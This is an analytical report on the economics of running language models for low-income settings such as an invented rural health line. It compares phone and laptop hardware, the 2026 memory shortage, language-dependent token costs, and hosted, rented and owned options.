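Guo and colleagues conclude from hobbyists' measurements that a $200 laptop or an $80 single-board computer generates text about as fast as people listen or read. The speed rule makes this plausible. Speech runs at three or four tokens a second, and half the ceiling of a Raspberry Pi 5 is about 10 tokens a second for a one-billion-parameter model and 4 for a three-billion-parameter one. But the hobbyists used mixed settings, so their measurements are weaker evidence than a controlled test, and the $80 price dates from 2023.

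Guo and colleagues also report that talking with a model aloud requires 2 GB of programs to recognise speech, translate and speak the answer, more than twice the size of the smallest language model they consider. A voice service for people who cannot read would therefore need about 3 GB of free memory, which is feasible on an 8 GB laptop but not on a 4 GB phone.

The most careful of these tests used a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-12700K processor and no GPU, which is not a cheap machine. In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on it: TinyLlama, Qwen2.5, Gemma, Phi-2, Phi-3-mini and Mistral. They gave the models programming exercises, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions from 14 academic fields, and recorded accuracy, time, peak memory and energy for each answer. The number of parameters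 predicted time, memory and energy use well but did not predict accuracy, and no model was best on every measure.

The calculations in this section can rule out models that are too big, but they cannot show which of the remaining models is best. The largest model that fits on a clinic's laptop may be slower than a smaller one and no more accurate.

### Heat, batteries and energy per answer

Phones have no fan, so they heat up when they work hard for several minutes. The software then slows the processor to protect it, which makes a phone's speed on the first question a poor guide to its speed on the twentieth in a row. Benchmarks are often designed to avoid this slowdown. Harada and colleagues, for instance, paused before each question to let the machine cool.

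Their study gives some evidence of what heat might do, because they also capped the processor's speed and limited its memory to imitate weaker machines. Answers took longer, but accuracy stayed the same. Energy use rose by less than time did, and the largest models were affected most. A hot phone should likewise give equally good answers more slowly, though a phone in a tin-roofed clinic may slow down further than a capped desktop. The simplest way to find out is to unplug the phone, ask it questions back to back for 20 minutes on a hot afternoon, and note the speed at the end and the battery charge used.

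One widely available energy figure is badly wrong for estimating a phone's energy use. Miranda and colleagues write that generating text can use 0.042 kilowatt-hours, and equate this with 9% of a phone charge. But the 5,000 milliampere-hour battery of a typical budget phone holds only about 0.019 kilowatt-hours, less than half that amount. The figure comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who in 2024 measured models on data-centre GPUs and reported the energy for 1,000 answers, so each answer used 0.042 watt-hours. Even this corrected figure is no guide to a phone's energy use, because a data-centre GPU does the work quite differently.

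Miranda and colleagues cite more realistic measurements from a Raspberry Pi, on which quantised models used several joules per token. At 3 to 5 joules, a 200-token answer takes 600 to 1,000 joules, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 watt-hours. A phone that used as much would give about 70 to 115 answers on a full battery, with the screen and radio also drawing power. Phone chips are generally more efficient than a Raspberry Pi, so the real number is probably higher. This would be enough for a health worker who asks 20 questions a day, but a shared phone in a waiting room would need to stay plugged in.

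Electricity costs very little by comparison, and its availability matters far more than its price. Guo and colleagues estimate that an hour of study uses about one US cent of electricity at American household prices. That estimate looks high, since one cent buys around 60 watt-hours, more than most cheap laptops use in an hour. Power from a diesel generator might cost several times as much, but that would still be only a few cents an hour.

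### The phones people own

A basic phone, which makes calls and sends texts, cannot run a language model of any size discussed here. Estimates of how many Africans have a smartphone depend on what is counted. The GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, reports in *Looking beyond the cloud* that smartphones made up 51% of mobile connections in Africa in 2023, and expects 81% by 2030. The ICTworks figure cited earlier is that 24% of people owned one in 2024. Both can be right, because connections are active SIM cards. Many people have two, and people with no phone are not counted. A service that has to reach every patient should plan with the lower figure.

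Smartphones made up about 55% of the handsets shipped to Africa in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in TechCabal (2026), and about four in five of those smartphones cost less than $200. Ghorbani and Fattahi give the memory of mainstream smartphones as 2 to 6 GB. Miranda and colleagues give 6 to 12 GB as typical, which looks more like the upper half of the market. The lower range is the safer assumption, since nearly 60% of African smartphone sales are below $150, according to the market research firm IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026).

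Price relative to income is also a barrier. The $39 entry-level handset mentioned earlier costs 26% of average monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 16% across low- and middle-income countries, according to GSMA figures quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026). For the poorest fifth of people, Miranda and colleagues report shares of up to 48%. The Moroccan news site Le360, in *Africa's low-cost smartphone market comes under pressure as memory costs surge* (2026), puts the share as high as 73% for a low-income adult in many sub-Saharan countries, but gives no source.

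All of these shares refer to the cheapest phone on sale, which is also the least able to run a model. If $39 is 26% of a month's income, that income is about $150. Le360 reports that larger memory becomes commercially viable in phones costing $120 to $150. A phone that can comfortably run a one- or two-billion-parameter model would therefore cost an average earner 80% to 100% of a month's income at mid-2026 prices.

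Laptops are even rarer in homes. Ghorbani and Fattahi cite a UNESCO estimate that 89% of students in sub-Saharan Africa have no household computer. Schools, clinics and offices would therefore be the main providers of local models on laptops.

### The 2026 memory shortage

During 2026 the memory that local models need became scarce and expensive, largely because of AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the type of chip used for working memory. The Next Web's *AI is killing the cheap smartphone* explains how demand from data centres reduced the supply for phones. AI chips use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, which takes up more than three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM but earns margins of 70% or more, compared with 20 to 30%. The makers switched existing production lines to high-bandwidth memory instead of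 building more capacity. It took 2% of their silicon wafers in 2023, and The Next Web expects it to take 20% by the end of 2026. The price of one common type of phone memory rose 250% in the year to early 2026.

Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is such a large part of their cost. Le360 reports Omdia's estimate that memory rose from 33% of the component cost of a phone under $99 in the third quarter of 2025 to 64% in the first quarter of 2026. If the amount of memory and the cost of the other parts stayed the same, the memory in each phone became about 3.6 times as expensive and the total cost of parts rose by about 86%. No maker can absorb that increase on an $80 phone. 凤凰网 quotes Omdia's chief analyst, Manish Pravinkumar, as warning in August that makers could hardly earn money on a $75 smartphone.

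African sales show how quickly the effect grew. In the second quarter of 2026, total smartphone shipments to the continent fell by only 7%, but shipments of phones under $100 fell by 34%, or almost three million phones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026). The average price rose by $41 to $202, while shipments to South Africa, where buyers have more money, grew by 17%, according to ITWeb's *SA bucks Africa's smartphone market downturn* (2026). In the third quarter, total shipments fell to 13.7 million phones from 22.8 million a year earlier, according to Omdia figures in Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3 with another 25% drop forecast*. Sales of phones under $100 fell by nearly 70%, according to 凤凰网, while sales of basic phones rose by 27%.

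Part of the 70% fall reflects an unusually good third quarter of 2025, when sales of phones under $100 were up 57% on the year before. But the fall still left sales at less than half their level of two years earlier.

The shift to basic phones matters more for local models than the total. If the 2025 split of 55% smartphones and 45% other handsets held in that year's third quarter, about 19 million basic phones were sold alongside the 22.8 million smartphones. A 27% rise takes basic phones to about 24 million, and the smartphone share of new handsets drops to about 37%. This is a rough estimate because it applies an annual split to a single quarter, but only a large error would reverse the direction. GSMA made its forecast of 81% by 2030 before these changes.

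Omdia predicts that African smartphone shipments will fall 23% in 2026 and another 25% in 2027, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *机构：第三季度非洲智能手机出货量同比下降40%* (2026). That would leave shipments about 42% below their 2025 level. Worldwide, IDC expects 180 million phones under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. A few months earlier it had forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

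The size of that revision is a reason not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects total world shipments to fall 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), while IDC's figure is 12.6%. Both firms have become more pessimistic during the year.

It is less clear how long high prices will last. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028. In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), IDC goes further and declares the end of the cheap phone. That is a bold claim, because the industry has a long record of boom and bust in which high prices have repeatedly led to new factories. The Next Web, however, argues that the surviving makers learned from those busts to leave demand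 unmet, and that even China's main newcomer plans to move part of its capacity to high-bandwidth memory. A project that has to buy its machines before 2029 should assume that prices will stay high.

### What the shortage does to local models

New phones are becoming more expensive, and their memory is shrinking. IDC gives the example of a phone that had 12 GB of memory in 2025 and has 8 GB a year later at the same price, and warns that less memory limits devices' ability to run models locally. Counterpoint also reports that manufacturers are cutting memory. An 8 GB phone can still easily run a three-billion-parameter model. A similar cut on the cheapest phones, from 4 GB to 3 GB or 2 GB, would determine whether they can run a one-billion-parameter model at all.

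As phone sales fall, IDC expects buyers to keep their old phones longer or turn to used ones, so ownership will probably stop growing rather than fall sharply. A developer who wants an app to work on patients' own phones in 2027 should therefore test it on a cheap phone from 2022 or 2023, with 2 to 4 GB of memory and a worn battery. The app would still leave out most people in most African countries.

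Issuing phones to health workers is still workable, but the budget needs revising. At $150 a handset, equipping 1,000 workers costs $150,000. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30%, which would add $15,000 to $45,000. Le360 describes lenders such as M-KOPA and Watu that let buyers pay for a phone in instalments. This spreads the cost for an individual but does not reduce it, so an organisation that can pay up front gains little.

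Laptops have also become more expensive, and Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that memory costs are pushing the cheapest ones off the market. According to Gangwar, IDC thinks the end of 2026 may be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price, with some 16 GB models still selling for under $500. One laptop can serve a whole clinic, so the price increase per patient is small, and a refurbished machine with 8 GB of memory is enough for a three-billion-parameter model. Buying the hardware is easier than getting results from it. Guo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 318 Peruvian schools, where the One Laptop per Child programme raised the number of computers per pupil tenfold but did not change mathematics or language scores.

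A basic phone can reach a hosted model by text message or voice call, however little memory it has. The more people buy basic phones instead of smartphones, the stronger the case for a hosted model, at least for services that patients use themselves. A model running on a clinic laptop can also answer text messages through a cheap modem and a SIM card. The patient then needs no smartphone and the clinic needs no internet connection, but both need a mobile signal.

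## Comparing the ways to pay for answers

An organisation can pay a provider for each token, rent a GPU by the hour, or buy a machine. The cheapest option depends mostly on how many questions arrive, so the calculations from here on assume a service of a specific size, an invented health line for a rural district. When someone texts a question, a program adds instructions and a passage from the health ministry's guidelines, sends everything to a language model, and texts back the answer.

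The line answers 10,000 questions a day. Each takes 800 tokens of input (question, instructions and passage) and 200 tokens of output, which in English is about 600 words in and 150 words out. Over a 30-day month that makes:

- 300,000 questions
- 300,000 × 800 = 240 million input tokens
- 300,000 × 200 = 60 million output tokens
- 300 million tokens in total

Input and output need separate totals because most providers charge five to eight times as much for output as for input. A line that answers 300,000 questions a month is busy, since a district of 300,000 people would have to ask an average of one question each per month to reach that volume.

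### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often 100,000 to 200,000 of them. To build the vocabulary, developers usually start from single bytes and use an algorithm that repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Common English words end up as single pieces, but words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several, and the provider charges for each piece.

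Text in some scripts can take more tokens because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character of Amharic, Hindi or Burmese. The Amharic word for hospital, ሆስፒታል, has five characters, or 15 bytes, so a tokeniser that had learned no Amharic merges would split it into 15 tokens. Swahili and Hausa mostly avoid this problem because they use the Latin alphabet, but their words still tend to split into several tokens.

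*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

Vocabularies have improved since then, at least for languages with many speakers online. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one sentence in 20 languages under the old and new tokenisers. Telugu fell from 159 tokens to 45 and Hindi from 90 to 31, while English went from 27 to 24. Relative to English, the penalty dropped from about six times to two for Telugu, and from over three times to 1.3 for Hindi. The list included no language of sub-Saharan Africa, and Miranda and colleagues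 still report large penalties for some languages in their 2026 survey.

A service can get a reliable token count only by measuring its own messages and answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the tokeniser alongside the weights, and it runs on any laptop without the model. Providers of hosted models report the token count with each answer. Running a hundred real messages and their answers through two or three tokenisers takes an afternoon, and can show that a different model is cheapest.

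A threefold token penalty is a reasonable, cautious assumption for the example. If it applied to all the text, each question would take 2,400 tokens in and 600 out, or 900 million tokens a month. In practice, the instructions and guidelines can often stay in English. If the patient's own words make up only 100 of the 800 input tokens, each question takes 700 + 300 = 1,000 tokens in and 600 out, or 480 million a month. This approach needs testing, because a model may answer less well when it reads guidelines in one language and replies in another.

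### Four prices for the same service

The hosted prices here come from lists published in September and October 2026 and include one increase that Google had scheduled for 1 December. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the health line's monthly bill for 240 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens would be 240 × $0.10 + 60 × $0.50 = $54.

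At the other end, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, at $10 and $50, so the same month would cost $5,400. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) reports that the price of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, doubled on 1 December to $4 and $20, which would make the month cost $2,160.

A GPU rented around the clock costs the same however few questions it is used to answer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, which is about $1,716 for a month of 730 hours.

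*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) provides measurements for the owned machine. The cheapest card it covers is Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, a $500 gaming card with 16 GB of memory, which is ample for a quantised 8-billion-parameter model. With 16 people using it at once, the card produced 366 tokens a second and began each answer in about 0.4 seconds. The health line needs an average of only 23 tokens a second, so the card should handle even a sharp morning peak. If the rest of the computer and a backup battery cost another $1,000, and the machine lasts two years and draws an average of 100 watts at the American commercial rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the total is about $71 a month. The memory shortage has probably raised the price of the card since January, however.

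| Way to pay | Month at 300 million tokens | Month at 900 million tokens | Per 1,000 questions at 300 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap hosted model (GPT-6 Luna) | $54 | $162 | $0.18 |
| Frontier hosted model (Gemini 4 Argon) | $2,160 | $6,480 | $7.20 |
| Frontier hosted model (GPT-6 Astra) | $5,400 | $16,200 | $18.00 |
| Rented H100 | $1,716 | $1,716 | $5.72 |
| Owned computer with a $500 card | $71 | $71 | $0.24 |

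The table leaves out staff and upkeep, which matter most for the last two rows, and ignores differences in answer quality. Even so, the hundredfold cost difference between two models from the same company is larger than any difference between ways of paying. Planners can therefore get most of the saving by choosing a cheap model, once they have established that it is good enough.

Renting a whole H100 makes no sense for this service. The owned machine costs about as much as the cheap hosted model, and less than half as much with the full language penalty, because it has plenty of idle time to generate the extra tokens. But $91 a month would not pay for much of a technician's time.

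Several pricing details can change the bill for a hosted model. The one with the largest effect is the charge for "thinking", the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Google charges for thinking tokens as output. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 1,000 thinking tokens before each 200-token answer, and OpenAI charged for them in the same way, the monthly bill would rise from $54 to $204. A health line that mostly looks up guidelines may not need the reasoning, and many models let the developer limit it.

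Discounts help less than they first appear to. OpenAI and Google both charge half price for batch processing, where the provider answers when it has spare capacity. That suits sorting yesterday's messages by topic but not replying to a worried parent. OpenAI also charges a tenth of the usual rate for input that it has recently processed and stored. If 300 of the 800 input tokens were the same instructions every time, this would save at most $810 of the $5,400 bill for Astra, or 15%, before the fee for storing the text.

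Google also has a free tier, with limits on use. Google uses the content from free users to improve its products, so most health services can't use this tier for patients' questions.

### When a rented GPU becomes cheaper

A provider's bill grows with each token and the rent on a GPU does not, so at some volume the two are equal. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues write this break-even volume as

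break-even volume = (price per GPU-hour × hours per month) ÷ price per token

in their paper *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026). With the health line's mix of input and output, GPT-6 Luna costs $54 for 300 million tokens, or $0.18 per million. The break-even volume is then $1,716 ÷ $0.18 per million, or about 9.5 billion tokens a month. That is 32 times what the health line uses.

Comparing costs by question is safer than by token, because the rented and hosted models may use different tokenisers. A question costs $0.00018 on GPT-6 Luna, so a day's rent would pay for 318,000 questions. If each question used three times as many tokens, break-even would fall to 106,000 questions a day, still more than ten times the line's traffic.

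GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, costs $18 per million tokens at this mix, so by the same formula an H100 pays for itself at only 95 million tokens a month, a third of what the health line uses. But a single H100 cannot run a model as capable as Astra, so the comparison is fair only if the service would otherwise have bought Astra and a much smaller open-weight model can do the job. In that case, GPT-6 Luna might have done it too.

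The formula also says nothing about whether the GPU is busy. Utilisation is the work a machine does divided by the most it could do, and it determines the real price of each token:

cost per token = price per GPU-hour ÷ (most tokens per hour × utilisation)

A token costs ten times as much at 10% utilisation as at 100%. Patil (2026) measured this in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* by running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 rented for $6.98 an hour. Patil tested seven request rates, with requests arriving at random intervals and each using 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The last column below gives the cost per million output tokens, and the first row extends the measurements down to the health line's traffic.

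| Requests per second | Questions per day | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 (the health line) | 10,000 | about $65 |
| 1 | 86,400 | $7.60 |
| 5 | 432,000 | $1.54 |
| 10 | 864,000 | $0.79 |
| 25 | 2.2 million | $0.37 |
| 100 | 8.6 million | $0.31 |

The cost per answer falls almost in proportion as traffic rises to about 25 requests a second, because an extra user costs almost nothing while the chip has spare capacity. Beyond that point, extra requests only lengthen the queue. The median wait for the first word was 0.1 seconds at 25 requests a second and 2.6 seconds at 100.

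The health line would use about 0.5% of this GPU's capacity. Patil's main criticism of calculators that estimate the cost of running a model is that they either rely on the user to enter utilisation or assume it is 100%. For a service as small as the health line, assuming full use would understate the cost by a factor of about 200.

Hosted providers avoid this waste by sharing each GPU among many customers. A clinic network can do the same on a small scale by sharing a GPU with other services or running other jobs on it overnight. Thirty-two services the size of the health line would break even with GPT-6 Luna if they shared one H100. Together they would send about four requests a second, which the chip could handle easily, so the main difficulty would be getting 32 ministries and charities to share a machine.

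Renting a GPU only in the daytime helps less. Azure charges $3.07 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, so renting one for ten hours a day would cost $921 a month, 17 times the bill for GPT-6 Luna. SemiAnalysis also reports that hourly rentals of all types of GPU were sold out in early 2026.

### Why published break-even figures disagree

Published estimates of how long a machine takes to pay for itself range from one day to 24 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the values each study put into the same simple formula.

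In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated that a $2,000 graphics card running a model of 24 to 32 billion parameters, which they call small, pays for itself in 0.3 to 3 months. Other papers often quote their threshold of 50 million tokens a month, above which owning the hardware is supposed to make sense. The health line uses six times as many tokens, so by that standard it should buy a machine at once.

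The threshold is just the line that Pan and colleagues drew between medium and large enterprises. Their formula ignores a customer's actual volume, because it assumes that the machine runs at full speed for 160 hours a month and that every token replaces one bought from a provider. It also assumes twice as much output as input, whereas the health line has four times as much input as output. It compares the machine only with frontier models, the cheapest of which are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out staff costs.

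Changing just one of these inputs reverses the result. Compared with GPT-5, the best of the small models recovers the price of the card in 2.26 months. Using the price of GPT-5 nano ($0.05 and $0.40) instead, with everything else unchanged, gives about 90 months. A 32-billion-parameter model may well be better than GPT-5 nano, so this is not a like-for-like comparison either. But if a cheap model would be good enough for a service, comparing with an expensive one overstates the savings.

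Knoop and Holtmann did use cheap models for comparison, and they also let the volume vary. Their formula divides the price of the hardware by the daily saving:

days to pay back = hardware cost ÷ (tokens per day × (provider's price − own electricity cost))

Compared with using GPT-5 nano, a $2,000 RTX 5090 card pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day and in 8,772 days at 1 million. The abstract's "under four months" therefore holds only for some of the paper's cases, such as the $500 card (73 days) or the RTX 5090 compared with the more expensive GPT-5 mini (59 days). Compared with Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model, the $500 card pays for itself in one day at 30 million tokens a day.

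The health line, at 10 million tokens a day, falls between their two volumes. Their method gives a payback period of 877 days for the RTX 5090, but it assumes equal amounts of input and output. With the health line's mix, GPT-5 nano costs $0.12 per million tokens instead of $0.23, which lengthens the payback period to about 1,700 days. They also counted only the electricity the card used under heavy load, leaving out the rest of the computer and the idle hours, which matter most in a service with little traffic.

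Patil puts the crossover at about 1.5 to 2 requests a second. That figure is for a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, running on two H100s at $13.96 an hour, compared with providers charging $12 to $15 per million output tokens. Patil's own costs, which are $15.25 per million at one request a second and fall in proportion as the rate rises, suggest a crossover closer to 1.0 to 1.3. For models that fit on one H100, Patil puts it below one request a second, which is outside the measured range. Extending the curve gives roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The health line, at 0.12 requests a second, is well below the crossover even against these expensive providers. Against GPT-6 Luna, the single GPU at $6.98 an hour would need about 11 requests a second, or nearly a million questions a day, to break even.

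Olympio and colleagues calculate that renting an A100 for $2,241 a month breaks even with paying per token at 3.7 billion tokens a month if the price is $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion if it is $0.15. The health line uses 8% of the first volume and 2% of the second. GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.18 is close to the lower one, so this study is the most relevant to a service that would use a cheap model.

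Their second conclusion, that no single GPU could ever reach break-even, is much weaker. It rests on an estimate that one A100 can produce only about 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation, or about 110 a second. But in the same experiments, when 200 people used the chip at once, each received 21 to 26 tokens a second, or over 4,000 in total. At 70% utilisation, that would be at least 7 billion output tokens a month, before counting any input. The low estimate seems to reflect the speed with only one or two users. Patil's H100 produced more than 6,000 tokens a second, which also supports the higher figure. A single GPU can probably reach break-even against a provider charging $0.60, but a clinic network lacks enough questions to keep it busy.

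| Study | Machine | Compared with | Load | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | $2,000 card, owned | Frontier models, from $1.25 in and $10 out | Full speed, 160 hours a month | Pays back in 0.3–3 months |
| Knoop and Holtmann | $2,000 card, owned | GPT-5 nano, $0.05 in and $0.40 out | 1 to 30 million tokens a day | Pays back in 8,772 to 292 days |
| Patil | Two H100s, $13.96 an hour | $12–15 per million output tokens | Measured from 1 to 200 requests a second | 1.5–2 requests a second |
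| Olympio and colleagues | One A100, $3.07 an hour | $0.15–0.60 per million tokens | Any | 14.9 to 3.7 billion tokens a month |

### How prices have moved

The price of a given level of language model ability has fallen fast, but the cost of renting the GPUs that run these models has recently gone up.

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score on a standard test. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. For example, the price of matching the original GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

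Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much lower figure, 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the price of running a whole test instead of the price per token, so a model that is cheap per token but writes long reasoning counted as expensive. They also used more models, and their data begin in April 2024, which excludes any price changes in the market's earliest stage. Epoch AI also settled on very roughly 5- to 10-fold in its February 2026 article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It conceded that the earlier figures ignored reasoning models and were probably vulnerable to models that do better on tests than in real use. The lower range is better for planning.

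Even 5-fold is too optimistic for a service that already uses a cheap model. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much the same for list prices. Models priced under $0.50 per million input tokens halved in price every 1.1 years, or 1.9-fold a year, although the trend explained only about a fifth of the variation. Du also estimated that the most quality a dollar could buy quadrupled during 2024 and did not improve the following year.

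The newest prices also stopped falling, and for a while they rose. The table gives the health line's monthly bill on successive cheap models from OpenAI and Google, using OpenAI's September price list, Google's May list, and prices from Yotta Labs and Morph.

| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Health line, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 / $0.40 | $48 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $36 |
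| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $123 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $120 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $150 |

The price of OpenAI's cheapest new model more than tripled from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4 nano, then fell most of the way back with GPT-6 Luna. The price of Google's equivalent also roughly tripled. The newer models are presumably better, so the price of a given level of ability may still have fallen. But a service that needed only the old level was no better off, and the cheapest model in the table dates from August 2025.

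Introductory offers add to the uncertainty. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026, and $1.50 and $7.50 afterwards. Morph reports the same doubling for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which would raise the health line's bill on that model from $405 to $810 a month on 1 January 2027. Older models can also lose their low prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of some models rose, usually because a low-cost host had stopped offering them.

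GPU rents began rising at about the same time. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, and its index price for a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand from AI agents and popular open-weight models used up the spare capacity, and higher memory prices made new servers more expensive, so some operators postponed building. Most of the market had expected newer chips to make the H100 cheaper. SemiAnalysis expected further increases. It sells data to the industry, which gives it some incentive to dramatise price changes, but it bases the index on negotiated contracts. Small customers usually pay publicly posted prices, which tend to lag behind negotiated ones.

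Token prices and GPU rents can diverge because better software gets more tokens from the same chip. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements in models and software alone cut the cost about 3-fold a year. Customers of a hosted service get part of this saving without doing anything. An organisation that rents a GPU gets it only by switching to newer models and software, and if it has signed a one-year contract, it cannot benefit from a fall in rents during that year.

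Falling hosted prices also weaken the case for buying. At constant prices, the $1,500 computer would save the health line about $45 a month compared with GPT-6 Luna and pay for itself in 33 months. If the hosted price fell 1.7-fold each year, the computer would save less than $1,000 over its life and never pay for itself. With the threefold language penalty, the saving starts at about $150 a month, and the computer pays for itself in about ten months at constant prices, or about 13 if the hosted price falls 1.7-fold a year. For a cheap text service, then, whether buying costs less than paying by the token could depend on how many tokens the tokeniser uses for the local language.

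### The costs of paying from a poor country

Because prices are in dollars, the bill rises by half in local money when the local currency loses a third of its value against the dollar. That increase is a minor problem on the $54 bill, but on the $5,400 bill it can exceed a budget that a ministry fixed a year earlier. Google Cloud lists prices in some other currencies, and customers who pay in one of them pay the listed local price, but the list includes no guarantee that this price will stay the same. Buying a machine requires nearly all the foreign currency at the start, so later changes in the exchange rate have little effect on its cost.

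Most providers expect an international bank card, but an organisation without one can use OpenAI's models through Amazon and be billed there if it already has an Amazon account. Google's paid service starts with prepayment, which ties up a little money but prevents a runaway bill if a program sends the same question in a loop. Banks usually add a few per cent for currency conversion, and some governments tax imported digital services, as Kenya does with its 16% value-added tax. A ministry that has to keep its data in a particular region pays OpenAI a further 10% on recent models, if OpenAI offers that region.

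The data connection costs little for text. A question with its instructions and guidelines takes about 4 kilobytes, or perhaps 10 with the answer and the overhead of a secure connection. The whole health line would use about 3 gigabytes a month, less than one of the five-gigabyte plans that the World Bank uses to compare prices. A weak connection can add to the bill. Google Cloud does not charge for requests that fail on its side, but a completed answer costs the same even if it is lost on the way back. If one question in ten needed a second try, GPT-6 Luna would cost the health line about $5 more a month.

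Sending the answers to patients by text message costs far more than generating them. An answer of 150 English words has about 900 characters. A single text message holds 160 Latin characters, or 153 when several are joined, so the answer takes six messages. In Hindi, a joined message holds only 67 characters, so an answer of 900 characters takes 14. At an assumed price of one US cent per message, the English answers would cost $18,000 a month to send, more than 300 times the fee for GPT-6 Luna. Even the frontier model would add less than a third to that. Trimming every answer to a single message would cut the cost of sending them to $3,000, saving far more than any choice of model.

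Speech can strengthen the case for owning a computer over paying by the token. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute to turn speech into text, so transcribing 300,000 one-minute questions a month would cost $1,350. Google charges $20 per million audio tokens to speak an answer and counts 25 tokens per second, so a one-minute answer costs three cents and 300,000 of them would cost $9,000. The total is nearly 200 times the fee for answering the same questions in text with GPT-6 Luna. The free speech programs that Guo and colleagues describe need about 2 GB of memory and would fit beside the language model on the $500 card. If they understood callers well enough in the local language, the owned computer would pay for itself in less than a week.

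## What models under two billion parameters can do

The cheapest ways to run the health line save money only if the answers are good enough to use. A model with fewer than two billion parameters, as released, can now follow instructions as well as models several times its size and solve most school mathematics problems. But it recalls far fewer facts than larger models and, in a working application, makes mistakes that they seldom make.

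LFM3-1.7B, which the American company Liquid AI released in October 2026, is one of the newest models in this range. In 4-bit format it takes up about 1 GB, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), and the memory rule gives the same figure. Other models in this range include Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (2024), and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models, which have 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters.

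Google's smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, is just outside this range, with 2.3 billion parameters, or 5.1 billion including its lookup tables, according to ApX, a site that lists model specifications. Alibaba's first open-weight Qwen4 model is much larger. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports its release on 4 December, with 35 billion parameters. Only about 3 billion are active at a time, and a quantised version runs on a 24 GB graphics card, according to 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). The model should therefore run about as fast as one with three billion parameters, but it won't fit in the memory of a clinic's laptop.

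### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Its scores mean little unless the reader knows what random guessing would score.

- **MMLU** has multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. With four options each, guessing earns 25%. **MMLU-Pro** is a harder version that covers 14 fields and has up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%.
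- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. With four options, guessing earns 25%.
- **GSM8K** has school word problems with a number as the answer, and guessing earns almost nothing.
- **AIME** is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing earns 0.1%.
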